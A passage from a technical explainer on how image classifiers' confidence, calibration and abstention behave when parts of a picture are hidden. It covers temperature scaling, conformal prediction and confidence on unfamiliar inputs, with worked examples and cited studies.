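| 0% | 12.0 | 5.0 | horn, 99% | 12.0 | 5.0 | horn, 99% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 5.0 | horn, 92% | 12.0 | 8.0 | horn, 98% |
| 20% | 7.0 | 5.1 | horn, 49% | 11.9 | 11.0 | horn, 71% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 5.1 | notebook, 13% | 11.8 | 14.0 | notebook, 90% |

In photograph A, "notebook" wins because the score for "French horn" falls by 7.5 logits, while its own score hardly changes. This suggests that the cover removed evidence for the horn, as it would if it grew to hide the valves and then the bell. But the cover could also lower the logit without hiding anything important, for example if its edges disturb the network's early filters. Repeating the sequence with another fill and a different outline would help to separate these explanations. The pattern also doesn't explain why "notebook" was ahead of the other 998 classes. Its logit started at 5.0, so the reason may lie in the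 uncovered scene or in a general bias of the network towards "notebook".

In photograph B, the score for "French horn" ends almost as high as it began, but "notebook" gains 9 logits. This favours confusion, because something about the covered picture now counts as evidence for "notebook". The cover itself is an obvious candidate, but it might have hidden something that counted against "notebook", much as hiding Laika's mouth raised the score for "miniature poodle". If "notebook" also gains about 9 logits in the empty-scene control, the cover alone is enough to explain the rise.

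Confidence alone doesn't reliably show which pattern occurred. A falling pattern can end in a confident error. If "notebook" had started at 9.0 in photograph A, for example, it would have ended with high confidence without rising. A rising pattern can also end in a weak guess if the other scores are close.

All the scores can also move closer together. Pearce and colleagues show that the size of the features entering the last layer acts much like temperature. If a cover halves every feature, it halves the differences between logits and lowers the confidence. This can't change the label by itself, except through the constant that the last layer adds to each class. They also find that these constants tend to be small, so they should matter mainly when the top classes' scores are otherwise close. A changed label usually means that the pattern of the features has changed as well as their size.

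When only one class's probability is available, its log-odds show how far it moved against all the others combined:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = z_i - \ln\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}$$

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the probability assigned to glasses for the picture of glasses drops from 0.9999 to 0.0002, or from 9.2 to −8.5 in log-odds. These probabilities don't show how much of the 17.7-logit drop came from a lower score for glasses and how much from higher scores for other classes.

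### Adding up related classes

A classifier can have low confidence in every individual class and still give most of its probability to a broader category, such as dogs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that many ImageNet classes look alike. A network may divide its probability among them because the exact class is hard to determine, even when the picture is similar to its training images. Pearce and colleagues find that the last layer's weights for related classes, such as dog breeds, partly overlap, so evidence for one breed also tends to raise the scores of others.

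The probability of a group $G$ is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

$$P(G) = \sum_{i \in G} p_i$$

Suppose a classifier gives a partly covered dog 0.18 for each of five breeds and 0.10 for "tennis ball". Its confidence is only 0.18, but the breeds add up to a probability of 0.90 for "dog". The entropy is 1.77, and most of it comes from the choice between breeds (1.45) rather than the choice between a dog and a tennis ball (0.33; the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). In the photograph of Laika on grass, the three leading classes were all dogs and add up to 0.51, so "dog" had at least that probability even though "miniature poodle" had only 0.23.

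WordNet's hierarchy already groups related classes. Starting from the original label, a tester can move up one level at a time and add the probabilities of all the classes under each new level. For "French horn", the levels are brass instruments, then wind instruments, then musical instruments. The tester needs to do the same for the competing label, because ImageNet has separate classes for similar objects, such as "notebook" (meaning a notebook computer) and "laptop".

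Suppose the covered horn gets 0.20 for "notebook", 0.10 for "laptop", 0.18 for "French horn", 0.16 for "trombone" and 0.14 for "cornet". The top label, "notebook", suggests a complete change of subject, but the brass instruments total 0.48 and the portable computers 0.30, so the full list still favours a brass instrument. If "notebook" and "laptop" totalled 0.90, the network would have switched to a different kind of object.

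The sum of scores for a group of related classes has to use probabilities, not logits. It also favours large groups. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so an even split across all classes would give "dog" over 0.1 and "French horn" 0.001. Comparing the sum with its value for an empty scene shows how much the object adds. The groups should be fixed before the test, since almost any set of high-scoring classes can be given a common name afterwards.

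### Scores that need not sum to one

Some classifiers replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Each score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that class's logit. Cat and dog can therefore both score high in a picture that contains both animals, or both score low in a picture of a cactus. Adding the same constant to every logit now changes the scores. For example, adding 10 to the logits (2, 0, −8) raises the scores from 0.88, 0.50 and 0.0003 to more than 0.999 for the first two classes and 0.88 for the third.

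Applying this formula to the logits of a network trained with softmax doesn't solve the problem, because training didn't set their overall level. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) instead adds a second output layer to an already trained network and trains that layer to make a yes-or-no prediction for each class. The original layer still determines the label, and the new one produces heatmaps of the evidence for that label.

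One test on photographs of cars kept only the parts of each picture that a heatmap highlighted. With ResNet-50 and the basic heatmap method, the predicted class's score fell by an average of 48.9% when the map came from the softmax layer and 3.8% when it came from the sigmoid layer. With VGG-16, an older network, the score fell by 31.5% with the softmax map and 43.6% with the sigmoid map. The benefit of using the sigmoid layer therefore varies, and a better heatmap isn't evidence that a low score means the object is absent.

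Oh and Noh's sigmoid scores are also not probabilities that the object is present. Each ImageNet training picture has one correct class and 999 wrong ones, so Oh and Noh give the correct class as much weight as all the wrong ones together. With ideal training, this weighting would multiply the odds for each class by 999, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of about 0.1%, and a score of 0.99 to about 9%.

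*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) gives more direct evidence on absent objects. It compares softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs in networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On pictures from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the softmax network tended to make more confident errors. On damaged CIFAR-100 pictures, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

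Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks with sigmoid outputs on objects from 20 classes they had not learned. For a network trained on COCO, the largest logit separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.903. Using the largest softmax probability computed from the same logits lowered the AUROC by 19.6%, probably because COCO photographs often contain several known objects and softmax divides the probability among them. This shows that softmax is a poor way to read this network's scores, but not that a network trained with softmax would have done worse.

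Both studies used objects the networks had not learned, which is a different problem from recognizing a familiar object behind a cover. A sigmoid score can also depend on the surroundings. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) describes a test that removed objects from photographs and filled the gaps with plausible generated background. Removing objects that were only part of the context changed the classifiers' predictions considerably. If a cover hides the whole horn and the sigmoid score for "French horn" stays high, the network is probably responding to the player or the orchestra.

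## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy on occluded images

If a classifier labels the covered horn player "notebook" with a confidence of 0.9, it is tempting to conclude that the label has a 90% chance of being right. A tester can check that reading only with many pictures whose correct labels are known. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

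$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Few predictions in a test have a confidence of exactly 0.8, so testers sort them into bins, for example 15 equal intervals between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

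$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Bin $m$ contains $|B_m|$ of the $n$ predictions, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The ECE does not show the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident classifier.

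### How a good average can hide overconfidence

The table shows an invented test of 1,000 photographs. To keep the arithmetic short, every prediction has a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6.

| Share of object hidden | Right at confidence 0.9 | Right at confidence 0.6 | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 388 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0.096 |
| 20% to 50% | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 75.0% | 77.0% | 0.020 |
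| over 50% | 62 of 100 | 96 of 200 | 70.0% | 52.7% | 0.173 |
| All photographs | 540 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |

Calibration is perfect over the whole test because the classifier's underconfidence on the clearer photographs offsets its overconfidence on the heavily covered ones. In the most heavily covered group, confidence exceeds accuracy by 17 percentage points, and only 62% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

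With the same bins, the ECE of a mixture cannot exceed the weighted average of its groups' ECEs, which is 0.104 here, because opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel when the groups are combined. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) likewise reports consistently lower calibration errors from pooling all the medical images than from measuring each image separately and averaging the results.

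### Why calibration can't certify one label

A heavily covered photograph labelled "notebook" with 0.9 confidence belongs to several groups, which can differ in accuracy. Of all predictions made with 0.9 confidence, 90% are right, but of those with over half of the object hidden, 62% are. The accuracy might be different again for photographs with the same grey square in the same place. Each percentage is correct for its group, although any single label is either right or wrong. The narrowest group with enough pictures to measure accuracy is usually the best guide to a new case.

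A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores the picture and always reports how common each class is, as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out. With ten equally common classes, it could answer "French horn" every time with a confidence of 0.1, be right a tenth of the time and have an ECE of zero.

The ECE uses only the largest probability in each output. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes two models that both answer "no creature" with the same confidence but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". The ECE does not distinguish between their outputs, although a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently. The ECE is also the same whether "French horn" or "desk" comes second to "notebook".

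### Measuring calibration by severity

A calibration test needs labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on, including some that it gets wrong even when nothing is hidden. A test of what caused a label to change starts only with photographs that the classifier labels correctly when uncovered. Measuring calibration on only those photographs would inflate the accuracy and make the classifier look less overconfident than it is.

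The tester covers the photographs to different degrees, groups the results by the share of the object hidden and the type of cover, and draws a reliability diagram for each group. Photographs with real obstructions need their own groups, and someone has to estimate how much of the object is hidden. Gijzen and colleagues' occlusion detector could help with large collections, though it becomes less reliable as the obstruction grows.

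Each point on a diagram needs a sample size and an interval. In the invented test, the classifier correctly labelled 62 of the 100 heavily covered photographs with a confidence of 0.9. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 52% to 71%, well below 90%. With eight correct labels out of ten photographs, the interval would be 49% to 94%, which is compatible with a true accuracy of either 60% or 90%. Copies of one photograph with the cover in 144 positions aren't independent, so the tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole photographs, keeping all copies of each together.

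Two further scores use the full list of probabilities and need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and the log loss depends on the probability of the correct class:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2 \qquad \text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_{i,\text{correct}}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for picture $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a covered French horn 0.90 for "notebook", 0.08 for "French horn" and 0.02 for "trombone". The Brier score is 1.66 and the log loss is 2.53. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the classifier would still choose "notebook", but the scores would be 0.65 and 1.05. Ovadia and colleagues divide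 the Brier score by the number of classes, while Lehmann and colleagues do not, so Brier scores from different studies may not be comparable.

Both scores also get worse when a cover removes evidence, even for an ideal classifier. For the two bird species that differ only in their tails, its average Brier score is 0.095 with the tail visible and 0.5 with it hidden. A classifier that kept reporting 0.95 with the tail hidden would score 0.905. The rise from 0.095 to 0.5 is unavoidable, and the remaining 0.405 comes from overconfidence. Comparing classifiers at the same occlusion severity is therefore safer than treating a rising Brier score as a sign of worse calibration.

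### How the choice of bins can mislead

Wide bins can hide calibration errors in the same way as a mixture of severities. If 80 of 100 predictions at 0.6 confidence and 70 of 100 at 0.9 are right, a single bin for both groups has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.75. The ECE is then zero, but it would be 0.2 if each group had its own bin.

Narrow bins tend to have the opposite problem, because each contains few predictions and its accuracy varies by chance. Even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, ten predictions at 0.8 will show an average gap of about 0.10. With 1,000 predictions, the gap shrinks to about 0.01.

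*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that this upward bias also depends on accuracy and tends to be largest when accuracy is near 50%. In one family of networks, ECE either rose or fell as the error rate increased, depending on the number of bins. In an occlusion test, a cover that lowers accuracy from 95% to 55% can therefore raise the measured ECE even if calibration hasn't changed, especially if the group of heavily covered images is small.

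Using the same number of photographs at every severity removes the effect of group size. Repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins shows how much the result depends on the number chosen. Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid the nearly empty bins that often occur when bins have equal width.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues recommend, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax:

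$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To find $T$, the tester sets aside labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on, runs each through the classifier once and stores the logits. A search program finds the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on these pictures. Guo and colleagues report that this search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. The tester uses the same $T$ for every new picture. $T$ is above 1 if the classifier was generally overconfident and below 1 if it was underconfident.

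Suppose that the logits for a covered horn are 7 for "notebook", 2 for "French horn", and 0, −1 and −3 for the other three classes. The confidence in "notebook" is 99% at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 2$ and 60% at $T = 4$. The label is still "notebook" at all three temperatures because temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the logits, so it can lower the confidence of a wrong prediction but can't correct it.

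Temperature scaling often works well on ordinary test pictures. Fitting the temperature on similar pictures reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the original overconfidence partly to training that continues after the network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly. At that point, the network can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence.

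They also tested a correction with a full matrix of weights, the form that Sridhar and colleagues later used for MCal. Their version raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it had too many parameters to fit with the available images.

All these results assume that the fitting and test pictures come from the same distribution, which is not true if only the test pictures are partly covered. In the invented test, with two classes, a temperature of 0.63 turns a confidence of 0.9 into the 0.97 that suits the clearest photographs, while a temperature of 4.5 is needed to turn it into the 0.62 that suits the most heavily covered ones. A temperature fitted only on the clearest photographs would therefore make the classifier even more overconfident on the covered ones. In practice, networks are more often overconfident than underconfident on clear pictures too, so the fitted temperature usually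 lowers confidence, but it may not lower it enough for covered pictures.

### Direct measurements on covered pictures

Few studies have measured calibration under occlusion, and most of those are small or don't use photographs of single objects. In the closest study, Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures. For each encoder, they trained a simple final layer to name the class, such as the type of land use. They then added artificial clouds and shadows at five levels, with clouds covering about 20% of the picture at the lowest level and all of it at the highest.

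Average accuracy fell from 84% without clouds to 34% at the third cloud level and 15% at the fifth. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.04 on clear pictures, but at the third level it exceeded 0.2 for every encoder except one, which scored 0.09. At the fifth level it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost all of the encoders were overconfident. Low accuracy is unavoidable when clouds hide nearly everything, but a classifier can still report low confidence on those images.

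Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clear pictures for each collection, but this did not improve calibration on cloudy pictures. At the third cloud level, the average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on ordinary photographs. Averaging five final layers helped somewhat at this level, but for one encoder it made calibration worse at the fifth. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures, from 0.036 to 0.108.

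The paper suggests that the satellite encoders stay overconfident because clouds change their features too little for the final layer to lower its confidence. The evidence is a correlation across encoders, with one exception. Panopticon's features also changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all. The two groups of encoders also differed in design and size, so their training images may not explain the difference between them.

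The study is good evidence that occlusion can severely damage calibration. But its clouds have soft edges and vary in opacity, unlike a solid grey square or a lamp post, and the study trained only the final layer on top of fixed encoders. Its figures therefore don't predict the ECE of an ordinary photo classifier when something other than cloud hides part of the image.

The blog post *How occlusion structure breaks CNN digit recognition* reports a much smaller test of a convolutional network on moving handwritten digits. Connected covers made calibration worse, and they harmed accuracy, log loss and the Brier score more than scattered missing pixels over the same area. Van Woerden and colleagues found the opposite for vehicles, where scattered "rain" did more damage than solid bars. Digits are thick strokes on a plain background, so scattered gaps leave their shape readable and may add few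 misleading edges. The post gives its results only as graphs for one small network, but the conflict is a good reason to measure each type of cover separately.

The remaining evidence comes from related tasks. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) labels every pixel of satellite pictures and reports a tendency towards overconfidence in cloudy regions. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested systems that locate a named object among others. The correlation between confidence and the object's visibility was 0.45 for OWLv2, 0.25 for SAM 3 and 0.00 for Grounding DINO, whose confidence stayed flat as the object disappeared. Correlation doesn't measure calibration, but a score that doesn't change with visibility is unlikely to be calibrated at every level of visibility.

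*CAPTURe* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, on counting partly hidden objects. It measured confidence by asking the model directly how confident it was and by checking how often the same answer came up in 20 attempts. By both measures, confidence was slightly lower when the errors were larger, but the model was still overconfident in some cases.

### Calibration under other changes to the picture

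Much more evidence exists on calibration when pictures differ from the training data in ways other than occlusion. Ovadia and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 types of distortion at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE for slight distortions, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortions got stronger. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, did better under strong distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network's layers did not help with medium or strong distortions, so the ensemble's benefit doesn't seem to come from size alone.

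Minderer and colleagues tested 180 networks two years later and found that calibration still got worse with stronger distortions, but more slowly for vision transformers and another new design without convolutions. The network families that were best calibrated on ordinary pictures also tended to be best calibrated on altered ones.

Lehmann and colleagues found almost no such link under cloud. On a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, the ECE rankings for clear pictures and for the third level of cloud scored only 0.07. The two studies probably disagree partly because Minderer and colleagues compared very different generations of networks, back to AlexNet, while many of Lehmann's 16 encoders had similar ECEs on clear pictures, so their order could easily change under cloud. A low ECE on clear photographs may help rule out a very poor network, but it is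 a weak basis for choosing between good ones.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on naturally occurring changes, such as new medical scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Their list of changes doesn't include occlusion. The most effective correction for a single network was to fit the temperature on ordinary pictures plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. This probably works by raising the temperature, which would explain why it often made calibration worse on ordinary pictures. It didn't help ensembles, which did better with a standard temperature fitted to each network before averaging.

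For occlusion, adding partly covered images to the set used to fit the temperature seems more direct than adding textures. Roschewitz and colleagues note that an earlier method, which randomly altered the images used for fitting, depends on how well the alterations match those in later use. A temperature fitted on images partly covered by grey squares may therefore be wrong for images partly covered by foliage.

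Calibration results for CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with written class names, depend on the version and the test. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy, but *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites a later study that found it miscalibrated when used without further training. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) attributes the good results mainly to versions trained on WIT, a collection of pictures and captions. Versions trained on another collection, LAION-80M, were worse calibrated than standard networks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy but also increased calibration error on every test set.

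*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, without further training, has an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.4% across ten image datasets, from 1.6% on a set of everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite images. Both this study and *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) also use four standard sets of images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs: newly collected photographs, photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, artistic renditions and sketches. None of these datasets varies how much of an object is hidden, so the results can't replace a test on occluded images.

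### Using confidence to decide when to abstain

A system can use confidence to decide when to abstain, which means giving no label and perhaps passing the picture to a person. The threshold depends on how much worse a wrong label is than abstaining. If it is five times as bad, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is below one in five, which for a calibrated classifier means a confidence above 0.8.

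The next table applies that threshold to the invented test, so the classifier answers when its confidence is 0.9 and abstains when it is 0.6. Coverage is the share of photographs that get an answer.

| Share of object hidden | Coverage | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 400 of 500 (80%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| 20% to 50% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| over 50% | 100 of 300 (33%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
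| All photographs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The overall error rate of 10% is well within the limit. For heavily covered photographs, however, the average penalty for answering is 0.38 × 5 = 1.9 times the penalty for abstaining, so the system should abstain on all of them. The confidence threshold for Ngo and colleagues' joint network failed similarly when the decisive part of a bird was hidden.

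Abstaining helps only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by removing the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measuring the accuracy of the rest. The improvement in accuracy shrank towards zero as the clouds grew heavier, and for one encoder accuracy fell slightly. Raising the threshold is unlikely to solve the problem if wrong labels have confidence as high as right ones.

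Accuracy matters as well as calibration when choosing a classifier for this purpose. When Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one, the more accurate one had the lower total cost as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of pictures. They didn't run this comparison on covered pictures, where the calibration gap could be much larger.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

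Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, chosen so that the set contains the correct one at a fixed rate, such as 90%. It starts with $n$ labelled calibration pictures, gives each a score of one minus the probability of its correct class, and sorts the scores. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, it takes the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the sorted list, with the number rounded up, as the cut-off $\hat{q}$. The set for a new picture $x$ is

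$$C(x) = \{\,k : 1 - p_k(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

With 999 calibration pictures and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This is because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, though a poor one will produce large sets. "Coverage" here means the share of pictures whose set contains the correct label, not the share that get an answer.

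The argument fails if all 999 calibration pictures are clear and the new one is heavily covered. The cover tends to lower the probability of the correct class, so the new score is more likely to be among the highest 100. If the classifier gives 0.90 to "notebook", 0.08 to "French horn" and 0.02 to "trombone", the set contains only "notebook" and leaves out the correct class, "French horn". If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the set contains all three. Overconfident classifiers therefore produce small sets that look precise but often leave out the right answer. If 40% of covered pictures give their correct class less than 0.15, coverage on covered pictures is 60%, regardless of the coverage guaranteed for clear ones.

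Adding covered pictures to the calibration data, in the proportion expected later, restores the coverage guarantee on average but not for each severity. If 80% of pictures are clear and have 96% coverage, while the other 20% are heavily covered and have 66%, overall coverage is still 90%. A separate cut-off for each severity fixes this if the calibration data contain the same kinds of cover and the system can tell which group a new picture belongs to. Heavily covered pictures then need larger sets. With the bird's tail hidden, a set that names only one of the two species is right half the time, so most of the sets must contain both to reach 90%.

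## How confidence behaves on unfamiliar inputs

A photograph of a horn with a grey square over its valves may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Research on OOD inputs has found that networks can give nearly all their probability to one class for pictures that show nothing recognisable, yet their confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones.

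### High confidence on meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that people can't recognise but that a classifier labels with high confidence. Their program kept the highest-scoring picture for each class, randomly changed copies of these pictures, and replaced a class's picture whenever a copy scored higher for that class. For each digit, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable pictures that LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

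The search was harder with AlexNet and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the program changed each pixel separately, which produces images like television static, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. Even so, 45 classes reached at least 99%. When it built the pictures from mathematical functions that produce symmetry and repeated shapes, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

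Many of these patterned pictures contain a real feature of the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly. These pictures produce confident errors that are also clear cases of confusion, because the network responds to a feature that distinguishes the class even though the rest of the object is missing.

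These pictures came from a long search for high scores, so they show that such errors are possible but not how often a tester will cause one by covering part of a picture. A cover could still form such a pattern by accident, as scattered black patches seem to have done when ResNet-50 labelled a picture "crossword puzzle". A confidence threshold helps little in these cases. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting answers with low softmax probabilities helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

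Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any input produces high confidence once all its values are large enough. The proof covers networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are affine functions of the input. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later, and it must eventually stay in a single region. From then on, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

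$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

Here $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$ in that region. Unless two classes have identical weights there, one class's logit leads the others by a growing amount as $\alpha$ increases, and its confidence approaches one. Suppose there are two classes and the lead is $0.5\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 10$ the lead is 4 and the confidence is 98%, and at $\alpha = 20$ the lead is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. If every logit is divided by 4, the classifier still reaches the same confidence when $\alpha$ is about four times as large.

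Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, but the limit doesn't rule out high confidence on pictures without content. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise until each picture reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they reduced any value above the limit to the limit itself, at least 98.7% of the pictures still had a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in such noise end up at the maximum, so these pictures must have been mostly white with coloured specks.

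Pearce and colleagues object that this kind of scaling is a poor guide to unfamiliar photographs. When an input consists of only two measurements, the obvious way to make it unusual is to increase them. An unfamiliar photograph usually has ordinary brightness but shows something different. A grey square also changes the content, replacing part of it and leaving the other pixels as they were, so the theorem is little help in predicting how the square will affect confidence.

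### Lower confidence than on familiar pictures

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether confidence can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on three collections of small pictures, then ran them on pictures from other collections and on random noise.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
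|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| MNIST | random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | random noise | 77% | 0.88 |

AUROC, the measure that Gijzen and colleagues used for finding obstructions, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of familiar pictures that score above each possible threshold against the share of unfamiliar pictures that do. Here the area equals the chance that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half:

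$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{familiar}} > s_{\text{unfamiliar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{familiar}} = s_{\text{unfamiliar}})$$

Suppose three familiar pictures have confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The familiar picture scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. The average confidence on the unfamiliar pictures is still 0.82. If every familiar picture scored 0.99 and every unfamiliar one 0.91, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.

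Most of the conflict is resolved because confidence on unfamiliar inputs can be high yet still lower than on familiar ones. The digit network's average confidence on noise was 0.91, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher. Hein and colleagues found the same pattern in their CIFAR-10 network, whose average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test pictures, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. A score of 0.91 for a covered horn may therefore be unusually low for a particular network, although it looks high on its own.

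A good AUROC doesn't mean that most pictures flagged as unfamiliar really are, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar pictures are. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of familiar ones. If 100 pictures in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it flags 80 of them along with 495 familiar ones, so only about 14% of the flagged pictures are unfamiliar.

Confidence can also fall on one kind of unfamiliar input but not another. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for noise and for slightly altered versions of that noise. Average confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.26 on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. But average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.76 both with and without this training. A partly covered photograph is much more like an ordinary photograph than like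 noise, so such training may not lower confidence on it either.

### Feature size and direction

Pearce and colleagues explain the usual fall in confidence by what happens in a network's last layer. This layer combines a list of features $h$, computed from the picture, with a list of weights $w_i$ for each class. Without the small constants, the logit of class $i$ is

$$z_i = \lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

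where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the overall size of the features and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the features and the weights. In the trained networks that Pearce and colleagues examined, the weights for different classes had similar lengths and pointed in fairly evenly spread directions. If the lengths are all one and the spread is perfectly even, the confidence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h \rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}$$

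where $K$ is the number of classes and $\theta$ is the angle for the winning class. With 1,000 classes, a feature size of 12 and a cosine of 0.9, the confidence is 98%. Halving the size lowers it to 18%, and so does halving the cosine.

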